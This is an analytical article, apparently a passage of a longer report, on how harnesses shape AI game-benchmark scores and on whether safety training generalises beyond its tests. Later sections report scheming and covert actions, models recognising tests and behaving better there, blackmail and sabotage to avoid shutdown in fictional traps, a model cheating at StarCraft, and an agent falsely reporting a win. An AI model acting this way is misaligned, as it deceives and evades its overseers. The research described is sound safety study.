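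Symbolica's harness splits the work between several copies of the model. One copy directs the others and never plays the game itself. The others play and send it short summaries, so its memory doesn't fill up with game screens.

In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv wrote that the developers said the harness was not specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts, which Symbolica had published with its code. Other commenters agreed that the prompts contained a lot of information about the games, and objected that Symbolica was using games meant only for demonstration.

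A programmer who had worked on early versions of Symbolica's software, but not on this project, defended the project. He said the underlying software was general, but any harness has to describe its tools and how best to use them. In his account, the developers wanted to see how far a model could get with a simple, efficient interface if nobody told it any solutions.

Symbolica's scores for individual games support part of this defence. Two of the three games that had been public since 2025 were among its weaker results, with 7.1% on LS20 and 17.1% on VC33, while it got 97.6% on CN04. If the prompts had contained solutions to the older games, those two scores would probably have been higher. But Chollet's complaint was about domain-specific help, and advice on how to play this kind of game could raise the score on all 25. The announcement gives no result for the same harness with a neutral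 prompt, so there is no way to tell how many of the 36 points came from the advice and how many from the division of labour.

### OpenAI's case against the official setup

The official scores stayed low until the summer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8%. OpenAI found this score puzzling because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game.

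*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), by two OpenAI employees, attributes their models' lower scores under the official setup to the way it handled memory. The models produce private reasoning before each reply. The official program discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them, and had to work out the game afresh each turn. The program also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 screens fit within that limit.

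OpenAI kept the private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

So the official March setup did have a harness in the ordinary sense. Some program has to decide what a model remembers, and deleting the model's reasoning is as much a design choice as keeping it. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, already included both settings, and OpenAI had trained its models to work with them.

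Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considered general settings fair if a company offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons between companies uneven, but thought this acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

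### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it on the semi-private games in two ways. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It appears to be the March setup, or something close to it, under a new name. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra means preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

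| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

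This measures a harness's effect much better than the Duke test does, because it covers 55 hidden games and repeats the comparison at six settings. The adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 points and lowered the cost every time. Differences of a point or two within a column mean little, since the foundation runs each test once.

With the adapter, reasoning effort also made almost no difference to the score. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. There should be little private reasoning to preserve when effort is set to none, so much of that gain may come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. Neither OpenAI's post nor the foundation's gives separate scores for the two features.

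News coverage often set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses. The set of games can differ as well:

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Official, spring | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, July | Semi-private | 7.8% |
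| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official, July | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

OpenAI's comparison had a similar flaw. It put Sol's 38.3% on the public games ahead of the 30.2% that Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored, apparently on the semi-private games. It isn't clear which set is harder. In the March paper, the foundation called the public games easier, and Sol scored higher on them than on the semi-private games. But the testing policy ARC Prize had in place by November describes the public games as harder.

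Constantin is right about the mismatched comparison, but the article's title understates the model's contribution. Under the official harness, which seems to have changed little, the score rose from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7% in a few months, and the main change was the model. Sol had the same two memory features in July and scored only 38.3%. The adapter raised a good score to a nearly perfect one, which it could do only because Astra was already good at these games.

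The foundation now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness tests all models under identical conditions, and the foundation believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its makers designed for it. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking one move ago. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The foundation called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was a general intelligence.

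### Harnesses that rewrite themselves

Language models now write harnesses too. In harness evolution, a model reads the record of an agent's failed attempts, revises the harness, and tries again. Developers usually report the final score on the same tasks they used for the revisions, which is the Atari problem of tuning on the test game.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran the missing controls. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer, and gave every method a budget of five rounds. The simplest alternative left the harness alone and made five independent attempts at each task. These are the percentages of tasks that at least one of the five attempts solved, averaged over three models:

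| Method | Solved in five attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, same harness | 82.0% |
| Each attempt builds on the last, same harness | 87.1% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 79.0% |
| A separate harness revised for each task | 85.6% |

Rewriting the harness therefore did no better than trying again with the old one. Without this control, evaluators could easily have credited the new harness with gains that came from the extra attempts.

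Wang and colleagues then tested whether an improved harness would help on new tasks. They let the program revise its harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version using another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and a smaller model lost 1.4 points. They interpret this as overfitting, though they also suggest that a harness can improve little on Terminal-Bench, because a plain command line is enough for most tasks these models can solve.

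The result was very different on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The baseline was a fixed version of VISTA, a strong harness made by another research group, with its ability to store lessons in memory switched off. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3% with this baseline, 59.3% when it could revise its memory during the game, and 77.5% when it could also write its own tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1%, 25.9% and 38.2% in the same three setups. One tool the models wrote compared successive screens to see what a move had changed. On TR87, the game from the Duke experiment, Terra went from 11.8% to 100% with its own tools.

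These gains don't show whether the method's improvements transfer, because each game got its own revisions and Wang and colleagues never tested them on another game. But the model made the revisions itself, while it was still figuring out the game. The score partly measures a person's work if that person wrote a maze solver into the harness, but it measures the model together with its tools if the model wrote the solver after discovering that it was in a maze. Astra wrote its own solvers in a further test by the foundation, where it could run its own code. In a game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and another for predicting the patrols.

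### Where a general setting ends

Chollet's rule depends on why somebody built a feature and who can use it. Compaction passes easily because people use it for long conversations of every kind, while a prompt that explains how to approach ARC-AGI-3 games fails. Many harnesses fall between these two. For example, a harness might prompt the model to form a theory of its surroundings and test it against past observations. That is good advice for any unfamiliar problem, but the harness's developers may have chosen it from dozens of ideas because it worked best on these 25 games.

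Some critics would drop the rule and judge systems by their results. *momom2's Shortform* objects that harnesses are the obvious next step for problems like these, and compares the ban to forbidding models to reason step by step. The foundation's own paper gives this argument some support. Researchers first added step-by-step reasoning from outside the model, and companies later built it into the models themselves. The foundation expects the best harness ideas to be built in too, so help that the leaderboard rules out one year may count as part of the model the next.

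If hidden games determine the result, a harness that suits only the public games will do badly. The foundation's annual competition already uses fully private games to determine the winner, and teams can prepare for ARC-AGI-3 as much as they want. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). When an earlier entry by the same team won a prize in June, ARC Prize reported that the team had deliberately kept its harness generic and had found that hand-crafted tools made the results worse. That is one team's experience, but it is what the critics would predict.

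The public games no longer serve this purpose. By the end of July, three entries on the community leaderboard had reported scores of 99% or more on them, while a general-purpose agent that the foundation had adapted in May scored 5.2%. The underlying models may differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the harnesses alone. Some perfect scores also depend on practice. Agno, a software company, discloses that the 100% runs in its *ARC-AGI Arcade* reused what the agent had learned in earlier runs, so they don't test how it handles a game it hasn't seen before.

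Hidden games are the better test of which system plays ARC-AGI-3 best, but they can't show whether that system could handle a different kind of problem. The same studio made all the games, which share the same grid and controls and come without instructions. A harness full of advice about such games could do well on every hidden one.

A rule about harnesses covers only the software outside the model. A company could still train a model on thousands of imitation games and then enter it with the plainest harness available. The foundation also counts this as domain-specific overfitting, but it cannot inspect the training data. With Gemini 3, it found out only because the colours happened to appear in the model's output.

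## Language models playing Pokémon, NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games so that a model can't rely on what it learned about them in training. By contrast, fans have published guides and maps for Pokémon, NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, and language models have probably trained on much of this material. A model playing one of these games can therefore get game-specific help from its training as well as from its harness.

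### Pokémon harnesses

In the early Pokémon games, the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and fights eight gym leaders on the way to a final championship. The battles are turn-based, so players can take their time to think without being penalized. For most of 2025, the models struggled mainly to find their way around, because they could barely tell doors, trees and walls apart on the screen.

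Developers made up for this in the harness. A pathfinding tool lets the model name a destination and leaves the route to ordinary code. Other tools keep a map of the explored area or read facts directly from the game's memory, such as which squares the player can walk on. Harnesses also store the model's notes, since a full game is far too long for its working memory. These are some of the best-known runs:

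| Model | Game | What the harness supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Pathfinding, hints about the game, memory | Finished in 813 hours and 106,505 steps |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | A map, prompts, few other tools | Finished in 108 hours and 9,454 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Pathfinding, marks on squares the player can't enter, notes | Unfinished after more than 300 hours and 48,854 steps |
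| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished |

The numbers in this table don't support a ranking of the models. GPT-5.1 needed about an eleventh of Gemini's steps for a longer game, but a step is one decision by the model, and its effect depends on the tools. A model with a pathfinding tool can cross a town in one step, while the same walk may take twenty steps without the tool. Hours depend on how quickly a company's servers respond as well as on how well the model plays.

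Even two runs of the same game are hard to compare. Gemini 3 Pro took about 424 hours to finish Pokémon Crystal, four times as long as GPT-5.1, but the two models used different harnesses. Nobody had run all three companies' models through a complete game on one harness, because the developers of the main harnesses each had free use of only one company's models and running the others would have cost too much.

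The harnesses also changed between runs. The developer of Claude's harness removed a set of prompts tailored to the game, which made the test harder. But he also began marking spinner tiles, which send the player sliding across the floor, as obstacles. This made it easier to get through a maze that had stopped earlier Claude models.

Giving a model more tools doesn't always help it. *Research Notes* ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red and tried to improve their navigation with maps drawn in text characters. Almost no model could turn these into a usable map of an area, even when given walkability data from the game's memory instead of the screenshot. *Research Notes* concluded that the maps probably did more harm than good.

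*SpeedrunBench* (2026) avoids most of these problems by running several models on a common setup. It counts the frames of game time a model needs to win the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human world record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

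A fourth model, Kimi K3, never got past an early scene in which a professor hands over the Pokédex. The other three would look identical if the benchmark recorded only whether they got the first badge. But that badge is a small part of the game, and these figures don't measure how well a model would handle the later mazes.

### Seven agents with ordinary computer tools

In 2025, the AI Village, a public experiment in which several models work side by side, had agents play games without any game-specific tools. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes how seven agents each received a Linux computer, shared a group chat, and were given the goal of completing as many games as possible in a week. The agents could choose which games to play, and they did not win any.

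GPT-5 spent most of its playing time on Minesweeper, where its moves were about as good as random because it apparently misread the board. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and abandoned most of them after mistaking its own misplaced clicks for bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 reported winning Mahjong Solitaire but hadn't matched any tiles. OpenAI's o3 hardly played, and spent the week looking for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist. Claude Opus 4 had the best result, solving one of the six word puzzles in a game called Hurdle.

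Binksmith points out that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could beat Pokémon Red with tools carefully built for that game. Comparing those runs with the agents' results exaggerates what the tools contributed, because the agents had only 15 hours over five days, while Gemini's run through Pokémon Blue took 813 hours. The agents also had to use a mouse, which is harder than choosing among a few buttons, and some of their games, such as Tetris, keep running while the player decides what to do.

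Lack of time can't explain the Minesweeper result, though, since a person can finish a beginner's board in a few minutes. These models did have trouble reading screens accurately, and the Pokémon harnesses had compensated for it.

### Pokémon from screenshots alone

Later models needed less of this help. After more than a year of attempts, a Claude model finished Pokémon Red. *on getting unstuck* attributes this partly to tools, such as one for saving a screenshot to look at later, and partly to gradual improvements in memory and spatial reasoning. Anthropic later announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory.

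The harness for that run contained almost no knowledge of Pokémon, but the model knew a lot about the game. *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* repeats the experiment and examines the model's reasoning. It accepts that the result is real, but reports that the model used facts that appeared nowhere on the screen. On this view, "vision alone" describes what the harness supplied and leaves out what the model remembered from training.

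This is a fair correction, and Fable 5 may have needed remembered facts about the game to succeed. But those facts can't explain most of its improvement over earlier models, which knew the game too. Claude Opus 4.5 knew that it had to cut something down to reach one of the gyms, but it spent about four days circling the building and even tried to cut through the roof, although the tree it needed to cut was in plain view. Knowing the route was of little use until the model could match it to what was on the screen.

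The same blogger tested how necessary it was by choosing a Pokémon game that the model could not have studied. The test, described in *The Brave Wanderer*, keeps the vision-only rules and uses a Chinese translation of a fan-made Spanish game, released in January 2026. The player joins Team Rocket, the villains of the official games, in a new story with no guide "to recite".

This is a much better test of whether the model can find its own way, but some of its prior knowledge still applies. The player's base is a warehouse from the original FireRed, one chapter takes place in the same region, and knowledge of ordinary Pokémon battles should still help. A good result would show that the model can do without a walkthrough, but would be weaker evidence of how it would handle an entirely new kind of game.

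### GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win

NetHack players can't memorise a route, because the game generates a new dungeon each time. To win this old game, drawn in text characters, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god, which players call "ascending". A character who dies stays dead, so the next attempt starts from nothing.

Early language models made almost no progress in NetHack. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* uses a scale from 0% for starting the game to 100% for ascending. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average, at 1.57%. The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached only the third level of the dungeon.

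On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack after 37,140 game turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as the first recorded win by a language model agent, as far as Kenny could determine. Astra nearly won on its first attempt and succeeded on its third. It played on Hardfought, a public server, so it had only one life per attempt, each in an unknown dungeon. These conditions were much stricter than those of Go-Explore, which could return to a saved state after every mistake.

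In January, Kenny had believed that a model could win only if a person carefully built the right harness for it. He had built one himself and watched several models struggle with it. For the winning run he wrote no code and didn't even read Astra's. The model built a harness that

- presented the terminal screen with some added structure,
- let it send several key presses at once without blindly holding a key down,
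- handled tedious parts of the game in code,
- kept its memory in files, so that it did not have to carry one enormous conversation.

Both the model and the harness had changed since January, so the win doesn't show how well Astra would have done with Kenny's old tools.

In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the wins by AI agents and hand-written bots, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Astra did play a dwarven Valkyrie, which players often recommend to newcomers, according to NetHackWiki.

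But even this character usually loses. NetHack Scoreboard's *Combo Difficulty* (2026) lists 3,395 wins in 211,557 games with a dwarven Valkyrie, or 1.6%. At that rate, three attempts would produce at least one win about 5% of the time (1 − 0.984³). Many of the recorded games were probably by beginners or players who gave up early, so a skilled player would do far better. The 5% figure makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, but one win in three attempts is little evidence of how often Astra would win, or of whether it could win with a harder character.

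Ryan and colleagues' own system, made by the software-testing company Antithesis, finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, each of which produces a different dungeon. That is much broader evidence than a single win, but of a different ability. The system searches for a winning path through a given game, much as Go-Explore's first phase did, while Astra had to survive a game it couldn't explore in advance.

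### Help that the model builds for itself

The harness is full of tools specific to NetHack, but Astra wrote it, so the tools count as part of what the model achieved. If Kenny had written it, he would deserve part of the credit for the win. The tools probably wouldn't help in another game, but the ability to write them might. Agent57 was general in a similar sense, because it could train a new network for each game without a person redesigning the agent.

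Two other projects suggest that this ability isn't limited to Astra or NetHack. *Continual Harness* (Feng, Karten and colleagues, 2026) lets a model rewrite its own instructions, notes and tools while it plays. In Pokémon Red and Emerald, the model started without hand-made tools and reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a model with a hand-built harness.

The second project was in Minecraft, where players gather materials, build tools and can eventually fight a dragon. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty and told them to kill the dragon. The agents divided the work among themselves, wrote 2,783 programs and won without human intervention after 27 hours and 605 deaths.

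Even agents that build their own tools start from something people supplied. Faldor and colleagues' agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a standard library for writing Minecraft bots. As the researchers report, the agents had no other human-written tools for the game. With Mineflayer, they didn't have to play from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, as the AI Village agents had tried and failed to do.

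People also decide how a model may store and reuse what it writes, and this can matter a great deal. Feng and colleagues compared their harness with another called Hermes, using the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Both harnesses let the model write code. These are the results:

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
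| Actions on completed levels, relative to the human baseline | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

With Hermes, the model kept writing useful programs and then discarding them. It spent 86% of its tool calls on running code and only 0.07% on saving skills or notes. With Continual Harness, 62% of the actions came from saved skills. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the two harnesses had different stopping rules and Feng and colleagues had adapted their own to this benchmark. Still, it shows that a person can raise a score considerably by making the model save its work, without putting any knowledge of the games into the harness.

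It matters who wrote the code, what the model had to build on, and whether it could do the same in a game that nobody had prepared it for. Kenny's account is good evidence that no person designed Astra's tools, but one game can't show how widely the ability carries over.

### What an open book changes

Astra could also consult reference material while it played, including NetHack's source code. Ryan and colleagues call reading the source "practically a rite of passage" for enthusiasts, because the game explains so little. Astra therefore had no unusual access compared with a dedicated human player, though it could probably search the code much faster.

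Astra had the source code, so it didn't need to discover by experiment what a potion does or how a monster attacks. The run therefore can't show that Astra would have worked out the rules for itself. It tests whether a model can apply a huge number of known rules at the right moment, through tens of thousands of turns, without a fatal mistake. Kenny values NetHack for this reason, and observes that a model can explain a danger perfectly and then fail to act on its explanation.

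Source code can also reveal ways to win that have little to do with playing well. In 2019, a NetHack bot called SWAGGINZZZ won extremely quickly by predicting the game's random numbers and manipulating them without using up any turns. In August 2026, *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* described how its author used an AI model to find a NetHack bug that let a player duplicate wishes, then exploited it on a public server. Developers fixed the bug before the author could use the easiest way to get a huge score, so the author used the remaining wishes to summon krakens for the experience they give.

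Astra's 37,140 turns look like an ordinary game, and Kenny has linked to the server's record so that others can check. Such checks are worthwhile with this model, which apparently began cheating partway through a contest between AI-written StarCraft bots, according to a Kotaku report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). A model that found a shortcut in the source code would also have obtained that help for itself, but using the shortcut would not be evidence of skill at the game.

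### Montezuma's Revenge, ten years on

In September 2026, a published run showed GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3, with the game often paused while the model reasoned. According to Lobsterzelda's *Submission #6398*, the Atari version has three levels, and everything after them is repetition. Astra had therefore reached the point at which Go-Explore's developers called the entire game solved.

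The emulator in the Atari benchmark also waits for the agent to choose its next move, so DQN never had to keep up with a running clock. But DQN chose each move with one quick calculation, whereas Astra could reason at length about when to jump over a skull. Notebookcheck describes a similar arrangement for the puzzle game Portal, where a modified tool froze the game each time Astra needed time to reason.

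Human players put runs that use this kind of control over time in a separate category. Lobsterzelda's run is a tool-assisted speedrun, which a player puts together in an emulator instead of performing live. It finishes all three levels in about three minutes, but that time isn't comparable to one set by a person with a joystick. Similarly, Astra's run is evidence about its planning and its reading of the screen, but not about its reactions.

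A pause still helps much less than a state reset, because it doesn't undo a mistake or reveal where the next key is. Astra probably benefited more from what it had learned about the game in training. Lobsterzelda, for example, notes that the treasure room is in the bottom left corner and that a character who dies reappears where it entered the room. Fans and researchers have published many such descriptions of the game.

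The help compares with that of the earlier methods as follows:

| Player | Where its knowledge of the route came from | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| RND | About two billion frames of its own play | None specific to the game |
| Backward algorithm | One recorded human game | Saved states during training |
| Go-Explore, informed cells | Its own search | Saved states, a deterministic game during the search, hand-written code for rooms and keys |
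| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in part from text about the game in its training data | Pauses for reasoning |

Knowledge from training can partly replace a demonstration, since a player can use it to decide what to look for and in what order. It is harder to use than a demonstration because a written guide doesn't list which button to press on which frame. Aytar and colleagues' agents lacked similar information when they learned from YouTube videos, and they made up for it with a great deal of practice on the one game. Astra had to work out which buttons to press by reading the screen and reasoning about it.

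Nobody built Astra specifically for Montezuma's Revenge, either. The same model won NetHack and played Portal, while the Atari researchers trained a separate network for each game. The Atari benchmark was meant to measure general competence, and by that standard Astra's results are more impressive than a high score from an agent that can play only one game.

The run is a weak test of exploration, however, because Astra probably began with some knowledge of where the rewards were. A single published run also can't be compared directly with the Atari agents' averages over many games, since a video of one success doesn't show how often Astra fails. Testing Astra many times on a version with rearranged rooms and keys would show much more clearly how far it can get without remembered facts, as the fan-made Pokémon game does for Claude.

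A public forecasting question about when "weakly general" AI would arrive used Montezuma's Revenge as one of its criteria. The person who ran Astra on the game doubted that the run met the question's detailed requirements.

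## Safety training measured on the tests it was aimed at

When a test shows that a language model behaves badly, its developers usually train it to behave better and then run the test again. If the rate of bad behaviour falls, the model may have become safer, or it may have learned to behave well only on that kind of test. Exploration bonuses that did well on Montezuma's Revenge but achieved little elsewhere raised the same doubt. A mistake matters more with safety tests, because companies use them to decide whether a model is safe to release.

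The usual check is a held-out test, but some held-out tests are much closer to the training data than others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses three kinds. It tests for power-seeking with new text adventure games from the benchmark used in training, and for made-up facts with a different dataset. Its test of resistance to instructions hidden in a document changes the format by requiring the model to act through software tools. New games from the same benchmark are the easiest of these tests to pass without general improvement.

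### Training against covert actions

One of the most careful attempts at such a test came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers do not share. As a stand-in, they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in four steps:

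1. They wrote a short list of principles, which told the model not to act covertly or deceive anyone and to report conflicts to a person.
2. A model worked through training problems with the principles in front of it and reasoned about how they applied.
3. They trained the model on the good answers with the principles removed from the prompt, so that it had to learn to recall them.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that followed the principles, according to a grader that could see them.

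The models were tested on 26 held-out evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be unlike the training problems. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a harder test, a model was first trained to have a hidden goal and then given the same safety training. This largely stopped the model from pursuing the goal, but further attempts to provoke misbehaviour still succeeded.

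However, the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. To see whether this mattered, the researchers altered those parts of the reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more common when it did not. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the models improved partly because they recognized the tests.

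As a hypothetical example of how large this effect could be, suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of tests, its overall rate of covert action is 12.8%. If training raises the recognition rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 3.8%, although the model would behave no better in real use.

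In this example, recognition alone could not lower the rate below 2%. For it to explain o3's entire fall to 0.4%, the original o3 would have had to behave almost perfectly whenever it recognised a test. The training therefore probably changed the model's behaviour, but some of that change may apply only when it recognises a test. OpenAI has since acknowledged that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results, and gives o3 as an example.

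### Training near the test and training on principles

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down, a kind of behaviour it called agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude not to behave this way. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished their general training on text before Anthropic published the scenarios. These models therefore could not have read about the test, whereas game-playing models may have read about Montezuma's Revenge.

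The test averaged results from three traps, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first trained on similar scenarios. They had Claude generate tens of thousands and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the harmful action. For a second version, they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged the assistant to consider its values, then removed them before training. The assistant's answers now tended to explain why it was refusing.

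The third dataset was much less like the test. A user describes a difficult situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to match its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, with the amount of data in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads:

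| Training data | Amount | Misaligned behaviour in the traps |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, assistant also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | not reported | 19% |

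The best model trained on scenarios like the test and the model trained on advice looked the same on this test, but the advice-trained model showed the least misaligned behaviour overall on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

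Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to show the same thing in a released product. It was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Opus 4.5 also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Without the final rewriting, the advice data left the rate at 19%, worse than the plainest data similar to the test, so using data unlike the test was not enough by itself. The quality of the explanations therefore accounts for most of the fall in the rate on the traps. The evidence that training on advice generalizes further comes from the broader assessment.

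That assessment is also better evidence because the researchers tried many datasets and judged them largely by their scores on the traps, much as exploration researchers had tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. A dataset chosen this way may be partly fitted to the traps, even if none of its examples resemble them.

Another experiment trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories did not describe blackmail or similar traps, so the model had to generalize from its training.

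### Limits of the broader training

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. But they chose training environments aimed at harmlessness, which should reinforce good behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested a similar approach under less favourable conditions. It found that midtraining, a stage between a model's general training on text and its later training on how to respond, can help in favourable conditions, but its effects carried over inconsistently to behaviour the researchers could not demonstrate directly. Small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what the model had learned.

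Those experiments suggest that Anthropic's result depends on what the rest of the training rewards, and that a company may lose some of the benefit if it trains a model to put finishing tasks above almost everything else. They do not refute the result, because they used other companies' models, a single simple setting, and mostly one run per condition.

A model can also score well on a standard test but still misbehave in specific circumstances. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated questions, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. After this second round of training, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when the prompt resembled the original coding data, it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions.

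Training on aligned examples can make a model less aligned in the area those examples cover. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained four models on aligned answers about gender equality, privacy or safety. Misaligned answers became more common mainly in the area that matched the training data, while broad alignment tests showed no considerable increase. A developer who relied only on broad tests would have missed the problem, so they cannot replace tests close to the training data.

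Training on a test's failures can be sensible. Kutasov and colleagues think it is for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that it helped with a model that worked for long periods without supervision. After incidents during internal use, the company built tests from the failures it had observed, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. The tests copied the conditions in which people used the model, so even a fix that worked only in those conditions would have been useful.

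### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it has quickly become more common. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models in a few months.

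In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model had often written that it was in a test. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a report that accompanies a new model, that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). It gave the same reason for Sonnet 4.5.

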